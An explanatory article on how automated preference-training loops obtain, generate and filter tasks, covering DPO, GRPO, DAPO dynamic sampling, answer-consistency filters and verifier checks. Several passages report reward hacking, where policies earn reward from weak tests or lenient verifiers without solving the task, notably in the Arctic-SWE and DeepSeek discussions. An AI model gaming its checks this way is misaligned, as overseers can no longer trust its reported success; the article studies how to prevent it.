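# Generating and filtering tasks for automated preference training

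## How an automated preference loop uses its tasks

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text. Given several responses to the same input, it makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. In the early form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compared pairs of answers and marked the one they preferred. In an automated loop, software does the judging, so the cycle of attempting, judging and updating can run on its own for as long as it has tasks. Much of what its designers still have to decide is where to get those tasks and which ones are worth the computation.

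A task is an input for the model to handle, such as a question, an instruction or a programming problem with its tests. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each task. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the rollouts sampled for the same task at the same step form a group. The oracle is the component whose verdict the loop treats as true, even though it sometimes makes mistakes and nothing inside the loop corrects them.

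### One turn of the loop

A program-checkable task might ask how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:10. The loop draws this task from its store together with the stored answer, 155. The policy then produces eight rollouts, which differ because it picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw. Three rollouts might work through the hours and minutes correctly and give 155. Another three might subtract 14.35 from 17.10 as if the times were decimals and give 275. The last two might make a carrying error and give 165.

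The oracle here is a few lines of code that extract the final number from each rollout, compare it with 155, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It returned 1 for three of the eight rollouts and 0 for the other five. The task's pass rate, p, is the probability that the oracle accepts a rollout from the current policy. These results give an estimate of 0.375 for p, which is rough because there are only eight samples. This is a mixed group because the verdicts differ; if all eight were the same, it would be a uniform group.

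The verdicts become training data, either as pairs of responses or as a signed weight on each response. An optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters a little to make text like the accepted rollouts more likely and text like the rejected ones less likely. The loop then draws the next task, which is attempted by a slightly different policy from the one that attempted the train question.

Preference loops differ in how long they train the policy before sampling from it again. The longer they train, the further the policy drifts from the version that produced the attempts it is learning from. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues had the policy write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems. They turned these into some 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, trained on them for up to 5,000 steps before sampling again, and ran the loop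 four times. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question and updated the policy only once before sampling again.

A loop of this kind is headless, meaning that no person intervenes between turns. People still wrote the arithmetic problems and their answers, and chose the oracle. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), a 2022 Anthropic study proposed a loop that includes people, with preference models and policies retrained roughly once a week on new human feedback. By contrast, in Meta-Rewarding, which the survey also describes, one model writes the responses, judges them, and then judges its own judgements.

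### What the oracle returns

A program check returns pass or fail. It may compare a final answer with a stored one, as above, or run submitted code against a set of tests. Such a check takes little compute and is consistent, but it covers only what its author wrote it to cover. The check that Pang and colleagues used tested only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a rollout passes even if it reaches 155 through two errors that cancel out.

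A reward model is a neural network that takes a task and a response and outputs a single score. It is usually trained on human comparisons. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores on the same task enters this formula, so adding ten points to every response to one task leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 6 on one task and 4 on another therefore need not mean that the policy handled the first task better, which makes raw scores an unreliable way for a loop to compare tasks.

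A judge is a language model instructed to evaluate responses, either by choosing between two or by scoring them. Wang and colleagues describe a Google method in which the judge reasons about a pair of responses and then outputs "1" or "2". The method uses the probabilities of those two tokens as a graded preference, such as 0.6 against 0.4. It also presents every pair in both orders and averages the results, because judges tend to favour a response based on its position. In another version of the method, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10. The judge in Self-Rewarding Language Models awards up to five points, one for each criterion that a response meets.

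The type of task limits how a loop can judge responses. No program can decide whether a letter of condolence is good, so a loop over open-ended requests has to rely on scores or choices. Developers have reasons to prefer a program check where one is available. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its early reasoning model, with only rule-based rewards. It left out neural reward models to avoid reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. The full R1 pipeline used learned preference rewards only in its last stage, for helpfulness and safety.

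The field's usual terms do not classify every loop cleanly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) separates preference fine-tuning, which he associates largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used in domains such as mathematics and code. This distinction is useful for describing how laboratories organise their work, but Pang and colleagues' loop uses verifiable verdicts and trains on preference pairs.

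### Training on a pair

A preference pair consists of two responses to one task, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. With pass-or-fail verdicts, any accepted rollout can be paired with any rejected one, so the train question offers 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs. With scores, a common method is to mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) does this with eight responses per prompt. A judge that chooses between two responses produces a pair directly.

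The usual way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the task, y_w the chosen ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one. The policy, with current parameters θ, gives response y the probability π_θ(y | x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, often taken at the start of the round. The log of the first probability divided by the second is h(y), which is positive when the policy gives y a higher probability than the reference model does. The constant β > 0 controls how strongly the method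 keeps the policy close to the reference model, and σ is again the logistic function.

Before the first update, the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities, so h is zero for both responses and the loss is −log ½, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the input to σ rises from 0 to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. The training signal from a pair also weakens as the policy learns to rank it correctly, because the gradient includes a factor that is large while the policy ranks the two responses wrongly, relative to the reference, and shrinks towards zero once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

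The formula comes from the usual RLHF goal of earning a high reward without straying far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimal policy for this goal and solve for the reward, which gives β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the task. That term is intractable, but it is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. It cancels only if both responses answer the same task, so the loop has to sample several rollouts per task.

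The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Pang and colleagues saw the probability of correct solutions to grade-school math problems fall during training with plain DPO. They added a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs.

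### Training on a whole group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, skips the pairing and uses every rollout. It gives each one an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

G is the number of rollouts in the group, and r_i is the reward of rollout i, the oracle's verdict as a number. The mean and standard deviation (std) are those of the G rewards for this task. In the train example, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or about 1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484, or about −0.77. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers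 the probability of the rest. A clipping rule and a penalty for departing from the reference model limit how far the policy moves.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the earlier standard method, trained a second network, called a value model and often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces the value model with the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same task, which saves memory and computation but makes the estimate depend on a handful of samples.

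The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. It gives a rare success a large weight. If only one rollout in eight had reached 155, its advantage would have been about 2.65, roughly twice the figure above. Dr. GRPO, a later variant that Wang and colleagues cover, drops the division on the ground that it miscalibrates the size of updates across questions of different difficulty. With a reward model as oracle, the division can also erase the difference between a clear preference and a marginal one. Four responses that score 5.0 and four that score 5.1 receive advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 9. DPO in its basic form also ignores the size of the gap, since its loss uses only which response won.

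When all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, so every advantage in the group is zero. GRPO uses numerical rewards, so an oracle that only chooses between two responses needs an extra step. One option is to compare each response with the others in its group and use the share of comparisons it wins as its reward.

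### Fixed and renewed task sets

When the oracle judges all of a task's rollouts alike, the task provides no training signal, because no preference pair can be formed and every advantage is zero. Which tasks are useful also changes as the policy trains, since a question that now gets a mix of correct and incorrect answers may later get eight correct ones.

Many loops therefore keep only the tasks on which rollouts disagree. This rule filters existing tasks, and it can be used whether or not the loop adds new ones. A loop with a fixed task set reuses the same tasks in every iteration, so only the responses change as the policy changes. Other loops add tasks as they run, typically by having a model write variations on old ones.

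Pang and colleagues trained a model for four rounds on a fixed set of problems. Some problems were too hard for the model to produce any correct solution, so the researchers included the human-written solution among the winners. In the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, hoping to still get enough wrong answers. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6%. The last round added only half a percentage point, and the researchers suspect that the fixed set of questions contributed to this ceiling. That is plausible, but they did not run the same loop with new questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the tasks were exhausted or the model was near its limit. New attempts at the same questions did help, at least early on, since two rounds reached 78.0% while a single round with twice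 as many pairs from the old policy reached 74.8%.

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* for renewing the prompt set, because a static set wastes effort by treating all prompts as equally useful, and learning stops once the model has saturated it. Their system, eva, has a model rewrite the prompts that currently look most informative and then trains on the results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, it raised the win rate of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO. In its online form, which renews prompts during training, eva performed about as well as ordinary training on up to six times as many human-written prompts. The gains are large, but they come from open-ended requests with a reward model as oracle, so they do not show whether new questions would have raised the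 plateau in mathematics.

Mathematics problems are harder to replenish because a new question comes without an answer. The train problem came with its answer, 155, which was all the oracle needed. If a model writes the next problem, something has to work out the correct answer or judge the attempts without one. For some tasks, a program can do this by running code and recording the output. Otherwise a language model has to do it, and Pang and colleagues cite the difficulty of verifying correctness with a language model as one reason reasoning tasks are hard for loops that write their own prompts. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem because their reward model can score a response to any prompt, including a new one, though the score may be unreliable.

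## Producing new tasks from seeds

Seed tasks are the tasks a loop starts with, usually written by people. To get more, designers show a few seeds to a language model and ask it to write similar ones. Current models do this easily, but they can get the answer, the check or the task itself wrong.

### Writing new prompts

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin et al., 2025) traces the basic method to Self-Instruct (2022). Self-Instruct places a small set of seed instructions in a model's prompt as examples, and the model writes a new instruction in the same format. It then removes near-copies, which it detects by measuring overlapping word sequences. Evol-Instruct (2023) instead has the model rewrite a single existing instruction to make it more complex and harder. In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic used examples to generate more red-teaming prompts, which are requests meant to draw out harmful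 answers. Those prompts needed no reference answers, because a model compared the responses against written principles.

A generator that sees only a few seeds may keep writing about the same subjects. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) introduces SynPO, which generates prompts from keywords instead. Its seeds are 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. For each seed prompt, SynPO picks two random keywords from the prompt and a third from an unrelated one, then trains the model to produce the original prompt and answer from those three words. The unrelated keyword teaches the generator to ignore words that do not fit. To write new prompts, SynPO draws three keywords from a single paragraph of web text. A paragraph about beekeeping might supply "hive", "winter" and "sugar", and the generator might return a question about feeding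 bees in the cold months. Each round produces 50,000 prompts. In a sample of 1,000, the prompts were less similar to each other than those in Self-Instruct and two other collections.

After four rounds of SynPO, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate rose from 6.6% to 34.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare its responses with those of a GPT-4 version and corrects for length. The gain is large, but we can infer little from it about the prompts alone, because SynPO also trains a second model to improve responses and uses the improved versions as the chosen half of each preference pair. This second model learned from answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, so the procedure is less self-sufficient than "self-boosting" suggests. SynPO keeps a pair if a scoring model gives the two responses very different scores, but it doesn't test whether the prompt makes sense.

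CoT-Self-Instruct has the model write out its reasoning about the seeds, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it writes a new task. For open-ended requests, the model gets two seeds from the same category, because combining, say, a storytelling prompt with a coding prompt can produce an unnatural mixture. It lists what the seeds have in common, plans a new prompt, and writes it. For reasoning problems, the model gets two seed questions and writes a new one of similar difficulty, whose answer must be a single value or something equally easy to compare. It then solves the new question step by step and outputs the question and answer in marked fields so that a program can separate them.

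Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 5,000 problems from a pool of 893 seeds. They trained the base version of the same model on these problems with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on four benchmarks: MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The untrained model averaged 36.1%, and training on Self-Instruct problems raised this to 42.7%. Keeping the Self-Instruct questions but having the model reason its way to the answers gave 49.5%, and the full method reached 53.0%. About two-thirds of the full method's advantage over Self-Instruct therefore came from better answers and a third from better questions.

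After DPO training on open-ended requests generated by CoT-Self-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an average win rate of 53.9% across AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The average was 47.4% with Self-Instruct prompts and 46.8% with human-written prompts. Some of the lead over human prompts seems to reflect noise in the human set, since it shrank from 7.1 points to 4.0 when both sets were filtered with Rejecting Instruction Preferences, which uses reward-model scores.

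### Checking an answer that the model wrote

Suppose the seed is the earlier question about the length of a train journey. The generator might vary it by making the journey run past midnight, producing "A night coach leaves Paris at 22:50 and arrives in London at 06:15. How many minutes does the journey take?" The correct answer is 505, because London is an hour behind Paris. Overlooking the time difference gives 445.

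Yu and colleagues filter such questions by what they call answer consistency. The model attempts each question several times without seeing how it was written, and the filter keeps the task only if the most common final answer matches the writer's. The reasoning is that the writer had more information, having planned the question, so agreement between the two is some evidence that the answer is right.

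If the writer's answer accounts for the time difference and most of the solvers' answers don't, the filter compares 505 with 445 and discards a valid question. If the writer's answer also omits it, both answers are 445 and the question goes into training with a wrong answer. The oracle will then reject every rollout that gives the correct answer. Answer consistency therefore discards some valid tasks because they are hard and keeps tasks where the writer and solvers make the same mistake, which is a real risk when they are the same model.

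The answer-consistency filter still helped, keeping 2,926 of the 5,000 problems and raising average accuracy from 53.0% to 57.2%. A simpler filter, self-consistency, ignores the writer's answer, keeps a question if at least half the attempts agree, and stores the majority answer. For the coach question, it would store 445 if enough solvers made the same mistake. Self-consistency kept more problems, 4,034, but accuracy reached only 55.1%. With 10,000 problems that passed the answer-consistency filter, accuracy reached 58.7%.

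### Tasks that need an environment

An agent is a model that acts over several steps through tools, for example by querying a database or clicking through a website. A task for an agent needs more than a text instruction. A request to highlight the cells of a revenue column that fall below its average needs a spreadsheet with that column in it, and a program that checks the colours afterwards. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a training item for computer-use agents as an instruction, a starting state that a script can reproduce, and a function that scores the final state. These three parts have to be consistent. If the instruction names a column that has a different name in the setup script, no attempt can succeed, even if the spreadsheet and the scoring function are each correct.

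Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, give the model that writes tasks access to the tools first. It explores the environment and then writes the task in a format called Code-as-Task. In an online shop, it might look up a customer's order and produce the following:

- **Instruction:** exchange the blue kettle in order 1001 for the red one.
- **Verification function:** code that reads the final state of the shop's database and returns 1 if it records that exchange, and 0 otherwise.
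- **Example solution:** the tool calls that carry out the exchange.
- **Failure cases:** three wrong attempts, such as returning the kettle for a refund, choosing the green one, or doing nothing.

A program runs all of these and keeps the task only if the example solution passes the verification function and every failure case fails it. If order 1001 does not exist, the example solution fails and the program discards the task. It also discards the task if the verification function only checks that the order changed, because the refund then wrongly passes.

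Very few drafts pass all the checks. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the tasks, 47.7% of the drafts had a verification function that ran. Requiring the example solution to pass left 9.5%, and adding the failure cases left 5.2%. One of the researchers read 50 rollouts from each variant and compared the verdicts with what the agent had done. Requiring the example solution to pass removed many impossible tasks, but it also increased the share of wrong attempts that passed.

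The increase in lax checks comes from selection. Suppose 4 drafts in 100 have a verification function that accepts anything. All 4 survive a test that only checks whether the example solution passes. If 6 of the other 96 also survive, the share of tasks with lax checks rises from 4% to 40%. The failure cases counteract this. With them, the reader found no wrongly accepted attempts among the 50 rollouts, though a true rate of several per cent could easily have produced the same result in such a small sample.

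The format does not catch instructions that omit necessary information. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for help returning one of their latest orders without saying which one. The example solution passes because the model that wrote it had already picked an order, but the agent has to guess. With two recent orders, it might be right half the time, and the task would look like a sound one of medium difficulty.

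Even so, training the same 8B model on its own tasks raised its average success rate across four tool-use environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model writes instructions from the documentation and judges its own attempts, reached 12.9%. The two methods differ in both exploration and checking, so the comparison does not show how much the checks alone contributed.

### Valid tasks and difficult tasks

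A task is valid if the instruction is coherent, a solution exists, and the oracle accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. Its difficulty is measured by how often a particular policy passes it. Validity and difficulty are easy to confuse because a loop often has access only to pass rates. If a policy fails every time, the task may be too hard for that policy or impossible for anyone to solve. A moderate pass rate doesn't prove that a task is valid either, as the vague request to return an order shows.

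CUA-Gym tries to establish that a task is valid before measuring its difficulty. One agent writes two scripts, one to set up the starting state and one to produce the finished state. A second agent writes the scoring function from the instruction and a view of both states, without access to the scripts. Wang, Lu and colleagues split the work because an agent that writes both the scripts and the scoring function tends to write a check that retraces its own construction steps. The agents get up to five rounds to agree. Both scripts must run, the function must score the finished state 1 and the starting state 0, and its code must pass a scan for forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points merely because a file exists.

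Items that pass go to a panel of language models from different families, which read each item and vote on it. A strict majority must vote to keep the item, with a reworded instruction if necessary. The panel can spot a check that contradicts the instruction, or an instruction with too little context. But it doesn't carry out the task, so it can miss faults that appear only when an agent tries to. Models from different families can also all miss the same fault.

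Trial solutions address the first of those weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each item several times. The scoring function grades every attempt, and a separate model judges the final screenshot against a list of criteria. If the two grades keep disagreeing, CUA-Gym sends the scoring function back for revision. The second grade guards against lax checks, which can let a trial solution pass without completing the task. If Claude always fails by both measures, CUA-Gym removes the item as probably unsolvable, though some of these items may only be too hard for Claude.

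The reviewers rejected about 3,100 items, and another 1,278 were removed after trial solutions. This left 32,112 of roughly 36,500, a loss of about 12%. That rate is not comparable to the 95% that Code-as-Task discarded, because CUA-Gym's pool contains only items on which the two agents had already agreed, while Code-as-Task counts every draft from a much weaker model. The 1,278 include items that Claude solved trivially on its first attempt as well as broken tasks, so CUA-Gym is filtering for both validity and difficulty at this stage.

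*ProgAgent* (Li, He et al., 2026) keeps the two further apart. One model turns example tasks and a subject area into a short description of a business workflow. Claude Opus 4.6 then builds the database, files, tools, instruction, verifier and a reference solution. If the reference solution fails, Claude repairs the task until the solution passes. This proves that some sequence of tool calls earns the reward, but not that the reward is for the right thing, because the repair may change the verifier and the solution may pass only because the verifier has become too lenient.

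A second agent then audits the task. It writes its own solver for the largest version, compares the verifier with the instruction, and fixes any problems it finds. Writing a new solver can expose assumptions that the builder never wrote down. But the audit is not very independent, because the auditor is also Claude Opus 4.6 and its prompt begins with the statement that it has just built the task. If the model misreads an ambiguous instruction while building the task, it may well misread it the same way while checking.

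Only the last stage discards tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempts each task eight times in each of four versions, which have the same instruction but progressively larger databases and more files. A task is kept if its pass rate is above 0 and below 0.8 in every version, which means one to six successes per version. This kept 215 of 250 tasks. Eight attempts are too few to apply this rule reliably, because a sound task that the solver completes 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight, and only about one such task in ten would survive all four versions.

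A pass rate also depends on which model attempts the tasks and how. DeepSeek attempted them by writing programs that call the tools. Li and colleagues then trained much smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. When these models had to call the tools one at a time, the three larger versions of the tasks were too hard for them to earn any reward, so the researchers trained them only on the smallest version. The tasks were still valid, but DeepSeek's pass rate no longer indicated which ones the smaller models could learn from.

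### Tests that accept wrong solutions

CUA-Gym's agreement rule checks the scoring function on two states, the untouched one and the finished one. Programming tasks usually get the same kind of check. Each task consists of a description of a fault (the issue), a reference fix and a suite of tests, and the standard check confirms that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass once the reference fix is applied. It does not show whether the tests would also fail on the many incorrect fixes that a policy might try.

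Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, measured how many tasks with loose tests pass the standard check. They took 21,099 tasks from three existing datasets rather than generating new ones, and 17,861 passed. They then gave each of these to a judge, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B with access to the reference fix and the tests. The judge wrote plausible but wrong fixes using only the issue, such as one that handles the reported case but leaves the general fault in place, and ran them through the scorer used in training. In 5,351 of these tasks (30.0%), a wrong fix earned full reward, and the judge rejected the task because its tests were too loose.

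The judge also wrote correct fixes that differed from the reference. It rejected another 17.6% of the tasks because their tests required a particular implementation that the issue did not specify. After further rejections, 7,500 tasks remained, including 1,233 whose issue the judge had rewritten to state what the tests required.

A model decides whether a fix is wrong, and it can misjudge. But the score comes from running the code, so it is stronger evidence than a verdict from reading alone. One wrong fix that passes is enough to show that a test suite is loose. Liu and colleagues regard 30.0% as a lower bound because suites for which no such fix was found may also be loose.

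The researchers ran two training comparisons with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. One compared the 7,500 accepted tasks with 7,500 that had passed the standard check but that the judge had rejected, drawn in the same proportions from the three datasets. The accepted tasks gave better results at all five points of comparison. This supports the judge's verdicts but overstates what filtering would gain in practice, because the control contained no acceptable tasks, whereas an ordinary unfiltered set would contain many.

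In the other, cleaner comparison, the researchers repaired the loose tests instead of discarding the tasks, and succeeded for 4,909 of the 5,351. They then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. The model with stronger tests scored higher at every comparison. It solved 59.1% of the benchmark after 200 training steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run each, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is easier to believe because only the tests differed.

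The model trained with the stronger tests was better, but it appeared to be doing worse during training. The loop retired a task as mastered when all eight rollouts in a group passed. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests but only 29.0% of those with the stronger tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false successes, since rollouts that exploited weak tests failed the stronger ones. When accepted and rejected tasks were compared, the better set had the higher retirement rate. By the same step, the loop had retired 35.3% of the accepted tasks and 23.8% of the rejected ones, some of which were probably impossible to master. A high pass rate during training is therefore not a reliable sign of a better set of tasks.

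## Keeping tasks on which rollouts disagree

A task provides no training signal while all of its rollouts receive the same verdict, even if the task is valid and its tests are strict. Many training loops therefore use only tasks whose rollouts disagree, and sample extra tasks to replace the ones they drop. When verdicts are pass or fail, a short calculation gives the number of extra tasks needed.

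### How often rollouts disagree

Suppose the policy samples G rollouts independently, and each passes with probability p. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G. In every other case the group is mixed, so

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The expected number of preference pairs follows from a similar argument. There are G(G−1) ways to pick one rollout and then a different one. The first passes and the second fails with probability p(1−p), which gives

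$$E[\text{pairs}] = G(G-1)\,p(1-p)$$

This average includes uniform groups, which supply no pairs at all. For groups of eight, the two formulas give:

| Pass rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Candidate tasks per task kept | Expected pairs per task tried | Expected pairs per task kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 12.9 | 0.55 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 1.01 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 1.76 | 5.04 | 8.8 |
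| 0.95 | 33.7% | 2.97 | 2.66 | 7.9 |

Both formulas give the same result for p and 1−p, so a task that the policy passes 99% of the time requires as many rollouts as one that it passes 1% of the time. At either extreme, the loop tries about 13 tasks, or 104 rollouts, to find one mixed group. Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts. When p is 0.01, using 16 rollouts per task instead of 8 lowers the number of tasks to 6.7, but that is still about 108 rollouts, because only about one attempt in a hundred succeeds, whatever the group size.

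Counting pairs overstates the value of a balanced group, since all of its pairs reuse the same few rollouts. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) trained one version of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one random pair per group and another on the average loss over all the pairs in each group. Both versions averaged 60.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, so in this setting, at least, whether a group had any pairs mattered much more than how many it had.

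The formulas apply to one task at a time, so applying them to the average pass rate of a whole task set can be badly misleading. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to answer questions by writing database queries in SQL. Before training, the model answered about 71% of the test questions correctly. If every training question had a pass rate of 0.71, more than 99% of groups of 16 would be mixed, but typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups in each training step were mixed. The model passed most questions nearly always or nearly never. Its rollouts also resembled one another. Even after training, 16 attempts at a test question contained only 3.4 different queries on average.

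### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

The best-known way to fill a batch with mixed groups is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in *DAPO*, a modified version of GRPO. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training set.
2. Copy the current policy. The copy will generate the rollouts.
3. Sample G rollouts for each task in the batch.
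4. Score every rollout with the oracle.
5. Drop each group with either 0 or G correct rollouts, and add the others to a buffer.
6. If the buffer holds fewer than N groups, return to the first line and draw more tasks.
7. Once the buffer is full, compute each rollout's advantage within its own group.
8. Update the policy on the buffered rollouts, then start again.

The policy does not change while the buffer fills, so all the groups in a batch come from the same version of it. When the algorithm drops a group, it keeps the task in the training set, so the loop may later draw a problem again even if the policy solved it 16 times out of 16.

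Dynamic sampling replaces uniform groups so that every group in the batch contributes to the update. Dropping them without replacement would do little, because their advantages already add nothing to the update. A batch of 512 groups of which 40% are uniform would then have only 307 that contribute, and the update would become noisier as the number of tasks the policy always solves grows and this number falls.

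The rule in the fifth line counts only correct answers, even when the reward includes other terms. DAPO also penalises very long responses, so 16 correct answers of different lengths can have different rewards and useful advantages, but the rule still drops the group. The SQL loop seems to have the same problem. Kakkar and colleagues added smaller rewards, such as one for using the right tables, partly so that advantages would not all be zero when every query succeeded or failed. But their filter, as they describe it, tests only whether the query returned the correct result, so it would remove those groups before the smaller rewards could have any effect.

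The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. A full DAPO batch has 8,192 rollouts, and if only 40% of groups are mixed, the loop must generate about 20,500 rollouts to fill it. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements in which generating rollouts took from 70% to more than 90% of the time for a training step. A uniform group uses its full share of that time even though it is discarded. Some later methods try to predict which tasks will be mixed before sampling them.

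The DAPO paper argues that extra rollouts need not slow training much, because a system that generates a batch in parallel spends most of its time waiting for the longest responses. This is convincing if the extra tasks run alongside the others, but less so if the buffer still isn't full at the end of a round, because the next round has its own longest response to wait for. In the paper's experiments, the model did reach the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling, because it needed fewer updates.

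### The ablation

An ablation measures what each part of a system contributes by adding or removing parts. The DAPO researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts for each. They began with ordinary GRPO and added one change at a time, measuring accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

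| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving cut-off responses out of the loss | 36% |
| + letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for very long responses | 41% |
| + weighting all tokens equally, whatever the response length | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling produced the largest single gain, but the ablation is cumulative, so its eight points were measured on a system that already had the four other changes. The table does not show how much it would add to plain GRPO, or how the final system would perform without one of the earlier changes. The order may well matter, because the second change was meant to stop the responses in a group from becoming nearly identical, and more varied responses also make mixed groups more common. If the researchers had added dynamic sampling first, the measured gains from these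 two changes might have been different.

The researchers also ran a baseline with and without dynamic sampling, and it reached the same accuracy faster with dynamic sampling. The gain therefore probably does not depend entirely on the order of the table, though this comparison concerns speed, not the final score.

The table also doesn't separate the effect of task choice from the effect of using more data. Dynamic sampling generates more rollouts and has more mixed groups in each update, but ordinary GRPO with a larger batch would have more mixed groups too, and the table has no such run. A fairer test would compare the total compute needed to reach a given accuracy. According to Gholipour and colleagues, this is rarely possible with published results: of the 80 methods they compared, only 12 were reported both to generate rollouts with less compute and to need fewer of them.

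Chance may also explain part of the increase. The researchers averaged accuracy over 32 attempts at the test, which removes most of the random variation from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. They report a single figure for each method, and eight points on AIME is between two and three problems. An increase of this size is unlikely to be pure noise, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

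Zhang and Stratos's results suggest that the gains depend on the model and the baseline. When they trained their four-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 60.3% on the six benchmarks and the full DAPO method averaged 61.8%, a gain of 1.5 points compared with 20 in the original study. They had adjusted the number of updates per round to suit GRPO, which probably made their baseline stronger. The amount of training also differed, since GRPO ran for 200 rounds of sampling with four updates each and DAPO ran for 80 rounds with 16 each.

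### Limiting the search for mixed groups

DAPO keeps sampling until the batch is full, so the time per step is unpredictable. Kakkar and colleagues instead fix the amount of sampling. For every place in the batch, their loop draws 12 candidate questions, generates 16 rollouts for each, and keeps as many mixed groups as it needs. If it finds too few, the remaining places stay empty and contribute nothing to the update.

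With 12 candidates per place, the loop can fill the batch on average only if at least one group in 12, or 8.3%, is mixed. The reported range was 1 to 15 in 192, or 0.5% to 7.8%, so the batch was regularly short, with between 8% and 67% of its places filled. At the lower end, the loop generated 3,072 rollouts and trained on 16 of them. The filter saves some computation because it runs before the trainer computes the probability of every token, but the rollouts have already been generated by then. Kakkar and colleagues do not compare this scheme with a run that had no filter, so their results cannot show whether filtering was worth the extra generation.

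*LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) generates fewer answers by stopping early. A model writes questions about long collections of fictional documents and then attempts them itself. The method keeps a question as soon as the model has given one right and one wrong answer, and discards it if the first W answers are all right or all wrong. This selects the same questions as always generating W answers, since later answers cannot undo a disagreement. For a question with a pass rate of 0.5, the model needs three answers on average to produce one of each.

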